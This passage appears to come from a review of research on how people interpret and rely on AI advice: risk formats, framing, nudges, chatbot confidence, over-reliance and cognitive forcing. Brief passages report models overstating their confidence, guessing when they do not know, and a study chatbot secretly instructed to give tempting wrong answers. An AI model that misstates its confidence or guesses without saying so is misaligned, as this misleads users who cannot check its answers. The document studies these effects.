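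Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the idea on 60 students in Salzburg who did not know Bayes' rule. Each student worked through 15 problems twice, a week apart, in different versions. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the student's written working followed the rule. Students met this standard 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. In shorter versions that gave the total number of positive tests directly, they met it 28% of the time with percentages and 50% with natural frequencies.

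Talking about groups of people is not enough to produce the benefit. In a second experiment, 15 students solved some problems with wording like "80% of women with breast cancer test positive" and others with wording like "if a woman has breast cancer, the probability is 80%". They reasoned correctly in 11% of cases with the group wording and 12% with the single-person wording. A message such as "80 of 100 ill people test positive, and so do about 10 of 100 healthy people" has a similar flaw, because its counts make the ill and healthy groups look equally large.

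*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help. Their advantage over percentages was smaller when both versions included pictures or both used the short format. In the full meta-analysis, which McDowell and Jacobs published in 2017, an average of 4% of people found the right answer with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies, as reported in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). The improvement is large but smaller than in the original experiment, and about three quarters of people still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies.

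Weber and colleagues found that many of those who fail convert the counts back into percentages and then have to use the complicated formula. The researchers blame habits from school, where textbooks teach probability with percentages. Others struggle with the arithmetic. According to *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, success drops sharply once a problem requires more than one calculation, even if each one is simple.

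Training people can help more than changing the format. Gigerenzer's *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could work out what a positive mammogram means from percentages. After they learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies (counts), 87% could. Part of that gain must come from the teaching, because physicians in a study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reasoned correctly only 46% of the time when given the information as counts. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, point out that people can also learn to solve these problems with percentages, and that mathematically trained people often do. They regard natural frequencies as a support for beginners, not the only format the mind can handle.

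All these experiments asked people to do the calculation themselves. An AI adviser can do it for them and report that about 8% of people with a positive test are ill. It is still worth showing the counts, because 8% looks wrong to someone who has just read that the test detects 80% of cases. A user who can't see where the figure comes from may reject it, just as many of the bidders in Elmalech and colleagues' company game rejected the best bid. The counts show that 103 people test positive, and that about 95 of them are among the 990 healthy people. It is plausible that seeing this would help users accept the figure, but the experiments measured whether people could calculate the answer, not whether they would believe an answer they were given.

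### Survival or death

Even when no calculation is necessary, the wording of a risk can change a decision. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 424 physicians and 491 graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer. They had to choose between surgery and radiation. Some saw how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others saw how many would have died:

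| | Surgery: alive | Radiation: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

Surgery is riskier than radiation at first but gives patients a better chance of surviving for five years. Only 18% of people chose radiation when they saw how many patients survived, compared with 44% when they saw how many died. The difference between 10 deaths and none seems larger than the same difference expressed as 90 survivors and 100. The wording affected physicians as much as patients.

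The right treatment depends on the patient, since one may care most about the next few months and another about the next five years. But the facts were the same in both versions, so at least 26 of every 100 people would choose differently depending on the wording. An adviser that uses only one version influences these people's choices without giving them a reason. It can avoid this by stating both numbers together, as in "of 100 patients, 90 survive the operation and 10 die".

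Patients can also infer a recommendation from how a risk is worded. A surgeon who mentions only survivors may be recommending the operation, and the patient would be sensible to take the hint. A conversational AI adviser may intend no recommendation and may only be repeating the wording of its source. If so, the patient learns nothing from the choice of wording but may still treat it as a recommendation.

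### Order, first numbers and defaults

An adviser that lists options must put one of them first, and the order can affect which one users choose. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* describes a well-documented effect of candidate order on ballot papers, which is small but noticeable across a population. The effect could be larger for an adviser's suggestions if users satisfice, meaning they take the first option that seems good enough. Similarly, an adviser that gives a price range must state one end first, and that figure can anchor the user's judgment.

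Defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing, can be much more powerful. Callaway and colleagues cite a survey in which 68% of participants in American workplace savings plans thought they were saving too little. Some companies responded by enrolling employees automatically and letting them opt out. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied one such company in *The Power of Suggestion* and found that many more employees joined. But a large share of them also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. A default that corrects the mistake of not joining can therefore also lead people to save at a rate that suits few of them.

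### What a neutral presentation can mean

Every presentation influences the user. A designer can try to balance the effects by giving both sides of a risk or by changing the order of options from one user to the next. Suppose two treatments are equally popular, but 60% of patients choose whichever is listed first. With a fixed order, 600 of 1,000 patients choose the first treatment. With a random order, about 500 choose each, which is fair to the treatments, as it would be to candidates in an election. But under either policy, at least 200 patients would have chosen differently if their list had been reversed, so random order does little for the individual patient.

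For questions of fact, a better test is whether users understand the information. If more people can correctly state the chance of illness after reading counts than after reading percentages, a designer has good reason to use counts, even though counts also change decisions. An adviser can test a preference, which has no correct answer, by checking whether it is stable. It could show the patient the survival and mortality figures one after the other and ask whether their choice stays the same. If the choice changes, the patient needs time or a conversation about what matters to them, and the adviser should not treat the first answer as settled. This check takes attention, so it makes sense for choosing a lung cancer treatment but not for choosing headphones.

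Another option is to remove the default and require an active choice. This works well when people want different things and know what they want. When the decision is complicated, some will put it off, which makes doing nothing the default.

### Making useful facts easier to see

A layout also determines how much effort it takes to find each fact. Callaway and colleagues used their model, in which thinking takes effort, to design nudges automatically. A nudge changes how a choice is presented in a way that predictably alters behaviour without removing options. These nudges made some facts easier to look up.

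In each round of the experiment, participants chose one of six options. A computer then drew a coloured ball, whose colour determined the option's payoff. Participants knew the probability of each of the three colours, but many of the 18 payoffs were hidden. Revealing a hidden payoff took one to four clicks, with one point deducted per click. Revealing all 18 would have used 36 points on average. An algorithm could reduce these deductions by a total of six points per round, and chose the reductions that would most increase the participant's earnings after deductions. In the comparison rounds, the deductions for three randomly chosen payoffs fell by two points each, for the same total.

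The experiment's payoffs averaged 75 points, with a standard deviation of 36. For example, suppose an option seems 20 points worse than the best alternative, but its payoff for blue, which has a 60% chance of occurring, is hidden. Seeing that payoff takes four clicks. It would change the participant's choice only about 18% of the time and is worth about 2 points on average, so they should not look. The algorithm, however, has access to the hidden payoff, which is 130. If it lowers the charge for looking to one point, the participant has reason to look. They find that the option is 33 points better than it seemed and switch to it, gaining 13 points, or 12 after the charge.

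Callaway and colleagues recruited 150 people online, excluded those who failed an attention check, and analysed 19 rounds per person. The results were:

| Average points per round | Random reductions | Chosen reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payout from the choice | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| **Net earnings** | **81.55** | **89.66** |

Net earnings rose by about 10%. Almost all of the gain, 7.60 of 8.11 points, came from better choices, and the rest from fewer clicks. Participants chose better without having to think more because the algorithm directed their effort to the facts that mattered.

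Unlike a real adviser, the algorithm had access to every hidden payoff. It could have recommended the best option, but the experiment did not test whether that would have worked better. Showing a decisive fact, rather than recommending an option, lets users judge the fact for themselves, which matters most when they distrust the adviser or have information it lacks.

The experiment's original prices varied at random, so participants could not tell which ones the algorithm had lowered. On an ordinary screen, though, a highlighted fact looks like a hint about what the designer wants the user to do. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of inference.

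The task also represents thinking as clicks, each with a visible price. Someone choosing a pension does not know in advance how tiring it will be to compare fees, and nobody can observe their thinking. A designer would have to infer the effort from behaviour, where it is hard to separate a person's cognitive limits from their goals. Callaway and colleagues expect that even a very simplified model could produce helpful nudges, though not optimal ones. Their later paper, *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023), extends the approach from designing nudges to predicting the effects of familiar ones, including defaults, suggested alternatives and highlighted information. Its experiments again used tasks in which participants' information gathering was visible, so they extend the theory to more kinds of nudge but have the same limitation.

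### How sure a chatbot sounds

Conversational advisers usually express uncertainty in words, and readers interpret them loosely. In a study across 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people what probabilities climate scientists meant by terms such as "very likely". Their answers were closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Adding a numerical range next to the term brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

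A chatbot's text may also fail to convey information that the model has about its own reliability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in chatbot answers with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

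Estimates of how likely a model's answer is to be right can be too high or too low overall, or they can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives every answer from a 55% accurate model a 55% chance of being right is well calibrated, but cannot tell which answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people and models could tell them apart by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while participants scored only 59% to 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

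In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some answers contained only that statement, about nine words in all. Others added a short explanation or a long one, which for GPT-3.5 had a median length of 115 words. Participants were sensibly less confident when the answer expressed doubt. But they were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them recognise errors. They scored 54% at telling right from wrong answers with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance.

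Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an adviser whose wording matches its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses to answers whose wording happened to match. People's confidence became better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants knew little about the topics and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell the user which answer is right, so honest wording should help more when the user can consult a colleague, look something up or postpone the decision. The experiment did not test any of these options.

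These models are old, but later studies also found that explanations can raise confidence more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of an explanation substantially affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

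An adviser that matches its wording to its confidence also needs a reliable measure of that confidence, and the model's own stated confidence may not be one. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five of six leading models either did not predict whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. The task was narrow, so the result may not hold for medical or legal questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces some overconfidence to models rating an answer more highly when it appears in the conversation as their own than when it appears as the user's. A developer can reduce this error by putting the answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence rating.

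A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and calculates how often each one guesses when it does not know the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The lowest rate the company lists is 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

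These percentages are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, slightly below the 67% that Artificial Analysis lists for Claude Fable 5.1. If one guesses wrongly on 59% of the remaining 40 questions and declines the rest, it gives about 84 answers, of which 24 are wrong. If the other does so on only 5%, it gives 62 answers, of which 2 are wrong. Both give the same number of correct answers, but a user who cannot check them should trust the second model far more. When the first model gives an answer, the user also can't tell whether it is a guess.

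### One answer, rewritten

Suppose a woman asks a clinic's AI adviser what her positive screening mammogram means. The figures are those of the textbook problem above, not current clinical data. A typical answer might be:

> This result is concerning. Mammography is a highly effective test that detects 80% of breast cancers, with a false-positive rate of only 9.6%. About 1% of women in your age group who attend screening have breast cancer, though individual risk may vary. I am confident that further investigation is warranted, and I recommend contacting the clinic to arrange a follow-up test.

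Every figure is correct, but the answer would probably leave her thinking that she has cancer. A better version would be:

> Most women with your result do not have breast cancer, but you need a follow-up test to find out whether you do. Of every 1,000 women your age who have this screening, about 103 get a positive result. Of those 103, about 8 have cancer and 95 do not. A lump or a family history of breast cancer would make cancer more likely, and I do not know whether you have either. The clinic has reserved an appointment for you on Tuesday at 10, which you can move or cancel.

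The new version does the calculation for her, because most people cannot do it even with natural frequencies, and shows the counts so she can see where the answer comes from. It gives both the 8 and the 95 because McNeil and colleagues found that people choose differently when they see only one side of a risk. It puts the conclusion and recommendation first in case she stops reading early.

The new version drops "concerning", "highly effective" and "I am confident". Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that a confident tone would increase her trust whether or not the answer warranted it, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy. The new version also replaces the vague sentence about individual risk with one that names two facts that would change the estimate. She knows both facts and the adviser does not, so she can act on this uncertainty by telling the clinic.

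The reserved appointment is a default that influences the woman's choice. This is reasonable because nearly every woman with a positive result would want the follow-up test, and she can still decline it. Reserving an operating theatre for a patient who has not yet chosen between surgery and radiation would be much harder to justify.

Some evidence supports each change, but nobody has tested them together, and they could interact. The figure of 8 in 103 might reassure some women so much that they skip the appointment. The clinic should therefore ask a sample of readers how many of every 100 women with this result have cancer, and count how many women come to the appointment on Tuesday.

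## How people weigh AI advice

A user who understands a piece of advice still has to decide how much weight to give it. Users over-rely on advice if they give it too much weight when it is wrong, and under-rely on it if they give it too little when it is right. Recent experiments have found many cases of both, and which one they find depends partly on how researchers measure the use of advice.

### The weight on advice

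When the answer is a number, researchers can compare a person's estimates before and after they see the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a homeowner expects a roof repair to cost $4,000, an AI adviser estimates $7,000, and the homeowner settles on $5,000. The homeowner has moved $1,000 of the $3,000 between the two estimates, so the weight given to the advice is one third. A weight of 0 means the homeowner ignored the advice, 0.5 means they averaged the two estimates, and 1 means they adopted the adviser's.

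The best weight depends on how accurate each side is. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the expected squared error is smallest when

best weight = U / (U + A)

where U is the user's average squared error and A is the adviser's. Two equally good judges should simply average. According to a review cited by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people typically move only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. With an equally accurate adviser this habit does little harm, since it cuts the user's squared error by 44%, compared with 50% for averaging. If the adviser's squared error is a quarter of the user's, though, the best weight is 0.8, which cuts the error by 80%. A weight of one third cuts it by only 53%. The same caution becomes more expensive as the adviser improves.

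The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to what the user already thought. A homeowner who expected $6,900 and hears $7,000 gets a weight of 0 if they stay at $6,900 and 1 if they round up to $7,000.

### Following correct and incorrect advice

In a yes-or-no decision the user can only keep their answer or switch. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe such decisions with two rates. H is how often users follow correct advice that contradicts their own answer, and F is how often they follow incorrect advice that contradicts it. If users never change their minds when the AI agrees with them, and the two make errors independently, then

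final accuracy = pq + (1 − p)qH + p(1 − q)(1 − F)

where p is the user's accuracy without advice and q is the AI's. Suppose the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. In disagreements, the user follows correct advice 70% of the time and incorrect advice 50% of the time. For 1,000 decisions, this gives:

| | Decisions | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 168 |
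| Only the user right | 140 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 798 |

The user's accuracy rises from 70% to 79.8%, which is just below what the AI would have achieved alone.

Improving on the user was easy here, because even a user who tossed a coin in every disagreement would reach 75%. To beat the AI, the user has to save more decisions by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting correct advice. That happens when

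(1 − F)/(1 − H) > [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the user's, which is 4 ÷ 2.33, or 1.71. This user rejects wrong advice 50% of the time and correct advice 30% of the time, a ratio of 1.67, which is slightly too low. Following 71% of the correct advice instead of 70% would be enough to outperform the AI. When the user is more accurate than the AI, outperforming the user is harder and requires H/F to exceed the user's odds divided by the AI's. A pair that meets both conditions does better than either alone.

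The first condition gets much harder to meet as AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the user has to be more than eight times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. A user with the habits in the example would be right 88% of the time, seven points below the AI.

Users can fall short because they can't tell good advice from bad or because they are too reluctant or too eager to accept any advice. Berger and colleagues separate these causes with signal detection theory, which measures discernment as

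d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The user in the example has a d′ of 0.52. With that much discernment, the model implies that they should follow about 90% of correct advice and 78% of incorrect advice, which would bring their accuracy to 80.7%. A user who accepts most of the wrong advice they receive may therefore be making the best of a weak ability to recognise it, even before counting the effort that checking takes.

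### How human-AI pairs perform

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together produced gains in tasks where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and losses where the AI alone was more accurate.

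These losses are expected under the condition above, because a user has to be very discerning to improve on an adviser much better than they are. Those experiments also predate current models. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, the user's involvement probably lowers accuracy in more decisions.

Berger and colleagues analysed a more recent collection of ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people disagreed with it in about a third of cases. In those disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

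Those rates imply that switching changed about 7% of all decisions from wrong to right and about 3% from right to wrong. If people had switched every time they disagreed with the adviser, those figures would have been 21% and 13%, nearly doubling the net gain. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews kept their own answers too often, even though they were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and their adviser was right 87% of the time.

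The cases they got wrong were not especially hard. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. That person would side with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, twice as often as the people who received its advice did. Those people seem to have found it harder to accept a better answer because they had already given their own.

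### Counting the same evidence twice

The accuracy formula assumes that the user and the AI make unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes are often related. Steyvers and Kumar explain in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a pair can outperform both members only if their accuracies are close enough, and that the accuracies must be closer when the members' predictions are more correlated.

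In the extreme case, the AI from the example is wrong only when the user is also wrong. Both are then right in 700 of 1,000 decisions, only the AI in 100, and neither in 200. The user is never right when the AI is wrong, so no way of weighing the advice can raise accuracy above 80%. Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right. When the two agree, they are right only 78% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

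Users who overlook this can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease before any examination. A blood test then gives a result that is four times as common in ill people as in healthy ones. The doctor also notices a symptom that is twice as common in ill people, so their odds of illness are 8 to 1. The adviser has seen the blood test too, along with a scan result three times as common in ill people, and its odds are 12 to 1. A doctor who treated these as separate opinions would multiply them and get 96 to 1, a 99% chance of illness. The correct calculation removes the overlap:

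combined odds = user's odds × adviser's odds ÷ odds from the evidence they share

The blood test alone gives odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 24 to 1, or a 96% chance that the patient is ill. The doctor would have put the chance that the patient is healthy at 1%, when it is 4%. The formula assumes that the results are independent once we know whether the patient is ill. The doctor and the adviser also both rely on how common the disease is, so for a rare disease their evidence overlaps even if they have seen different tests.

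Someone who reads a claim on a website and then hears it from a chatbot may take the chatbot's answer as confirmation, though the chatbot may have learned the claim from the same website. This overlap is easier to spot when an adviser lists what it relied on, but chatbot users seldom have such a list.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Declining to answer a question is sometimes the best response, but access to AI seems to make people much less willing to do it. Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that were likely to be missing from online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. Participants could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

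In Experiments 1a, 1b, 2 and 3, some participants could ask the AI about each question. In Experiment 4, its answer appeared automatically. In Experiments 2, 3 and 4, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
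|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with access to the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have given the AI's wrong answer instead of a right one they had or would have reached. Those with access were also much more confident. In Experiment 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

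Payment helped a little. In Experiment 3, where a reminder of the payment rule accompanied every question, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on how often participants declined to answer when AI was available, but the effect was similar with and without it. Paid participants in that experiment still made enough mistakes that, under the payment rule, the average one would lose about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

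Following such poor advice may have been sensible, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions it would fail. Steyvers and Kumar describe a study in which people expected AI to beat humans at many kinds of trivia, and that expectation is reasonable. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. Participants who trusted the tool had little reason to answer "I don't know" after consulting it.

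The effect of payment is better evidence that participants were careless. If the AI had fully convinced them, a few cents should not have made them consult it less. Some apparently had doubts but acted on them only when a mistake would cost them money. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it remains untested whether people would stop declining to the same extent with an adviser that is usually right.

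### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They tested for it in 1,372 people, using seven questions that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

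Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

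The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting answer on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Participants' confidence rose from 65% to 77% with the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In a second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per question. Time pressure lowered accuracy whether or not people used the chatbot. Under time pressure, participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice were 71% accurate when it was right and 12% accurate when it was wrong.

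In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, compared with 20% in the control group, and they also followed slightly more of its correct answers. This means they became more discerning, and not just more suspicious. But they also did better without the chatbot:

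| | Control group | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and 19 points in the group with payment and feedback. The difference between these losses could be due to chance, since each participant answered only one question without the chatbot. Trying harder raised accuracy in general, but there is no sign in these figures that it protected people from bad advice.

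### High ratings and unchanged donations

People can also think highly of an adviser and still act much as they would have anyway. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers carried out the winner's decision with real money.

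Participants rated the AI 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the human advisers 4.4. They also found the AI more rational and more convincing. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave more facts and reasons. Yet none of the differences in average donations was statistically significant. Participants gave £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

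These results are weak evidence that AI advice has no effect. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect that runs from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. Maier and colleagues calculate that the results are only 2.4 times as likely if the AI makes no difference as if it makes one.

The advice also left little room for donations to change. The AI suggested an amount in 64% of conversations. Its average suggestion was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90 and about £6 more than people gave without advice. If participants had moved a third of the way towards it, as people typically do with advice from others, the average donation would have risen by about £2, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. When the researchers asked the model how it would split the money, its answer all 20 times was to give the whole £97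 to charity. If it had recommended that to participants, the experiment would have been a much stronger test of its influence.

### What people say about trusting AI

Surveys often suggest that people would rather not take advice from AI. The University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) describes a study that asked 3,600 Americans to imagine getting stock market advice from human experts, AI or both together. People were generally less willing to follow the advice if they knew AI was involved, though this varied with who they were and what they knew about AI.

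Other studies reviewed by Steyvers and Kumar show how much these preferences depend on the task. People prefer human judgement in moral and life-or-death scenarios, but many prefer an algorithm for tasks that seem objective, such as estimating someone's weight from a photograph. In one experiment, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose to rely on a person instead, even though the algorithm was more accurate. However, they made that choice only once and never learned how it turned out. In later experiments with many decisions, people relied on AI selectively, based on its accuracy, its stated confidence and their own confidence. In one of these experiments, their strategy was nearly optimal.

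People may not resist advice when making a decision, even if they have reason to distrust it. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people set up fictional savings plans. They chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index, and the fees made one provider better however the market performed. Telling participants that the bank behind the chatbot advising them had an interest in their choice did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

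The Auckland and Bayreuth results come from different people and different questions, so they can't show that the same person distrusts AI and follows it anyway. Shaw and Nave measured both trust in AI and use of its advice in the same people. In their first experiment, a participant whose stated trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer from the chatbot. However, participants stated their trust after using the chatbot, so the experience may have influenced what they said.

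### Why the experiments disagree

People accepted correct advice 34% of the time in Berger and colleagues' data and 93% of the time in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Much of this difference probably comes from what people knew and had already decided. The first figure covers only cases where people had a judgement of their own and the AI contradicted it. The second covers questions on which people chose to consult the AI, presumably often because they were unsure, and it includes cases where the AI gave the answer they already had in mind. The same person could therefore resist advice in the first setting and follow it in the second.

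How people weigh AI advice also depends on the task. A film question has a correct answer, which the AI might know better than the user. How much to donate depends on what the user values and can afford, and most people can form a view about that without help. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study could admire the AI's facts about malaria nets and still see no reason to donate more of their prize.

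Higher stakes made people more careful in every experiment that raised them, but the sums were small and nobody risked losing a job or a patient. Larger stakes could lead people to check the advice more, or to rely more on an adviser they believe is more capable than themselves.

Researchers also decided how often the AI would be wrong, and this strongly affects whether access to it looks harmful. Shaw and Nave's figures make it possible to estimate the effect of other error rates. If people had treated the chatbot in the same way whatever its accuracy, access to it would have improved their results as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time:

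0.36 × 71.0% + 0.64 × 31.5% ≈ 45.8%

If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, the same people would have answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% on their own. Nearly all of the remaining 26-point gap between them and the chatbot would have come from correct answers they didn't use, mostly because they never asked for them. The experiment was designed to expose over-reliance, but with this more accurate chatbot it would mainly have shown people relying on the advice too little.

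## Making users think before they accept

Every adviser makes mistakes, so designers look for ways to help users catch them. Some safeguards make users think before they accept advice, and others make the advice easier to check or keep it away from users until they have judged for themselves. Researchers have tested the main ones on very different tasks:

| Safeguard | What it changes | Main test | Main cost |
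|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | When users see the advice | 199 people replacing ingredients in meals | Time, and less use of good advice |
| Explanations | How hard the advice is to check | 731 people solving mazes | Reading time |
| Questions about an AI's plan | What users examine | 214 people reviewing AI-written drafts | Time to answer |
| Independent judgement | Who settles disagreements | Reanalysis of 41,809 decisions | A second person in 22% to 49% of cases |
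| Personalised help | Which help each user gets | 1,280 people choosing exercise plans | Data on users and on the AI's errors |

### Three ways to slow users down

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they can see or accept advice. Doctors and pilots already use such steps, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with an AI adviser. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of questions.

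In one version, participants had to click a button to see the advice. In another, they had to answer first and could then change their answer. In the last, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI at all. The table shows how often each group picked the right ingredient to remove:

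| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing users to think before they accepted reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 64% to 48%, but they still did far worse on those questions than people without AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

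Overall accuracy hardly changed because forcing also seems to have made people use less of the good advice. Their accuracy rose 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell about 5 points when it was right. If people behaved the same way with other advisers, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 4 points. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest designers should save forcing for cases where the AI is unusually likely to be wrong or where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

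The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides little basis for choosing between them. Some take more time than others. If the 30-second wait works as well as the average of the three, it would add 50 minutes to 100 decisions and produce about one more correct answer.

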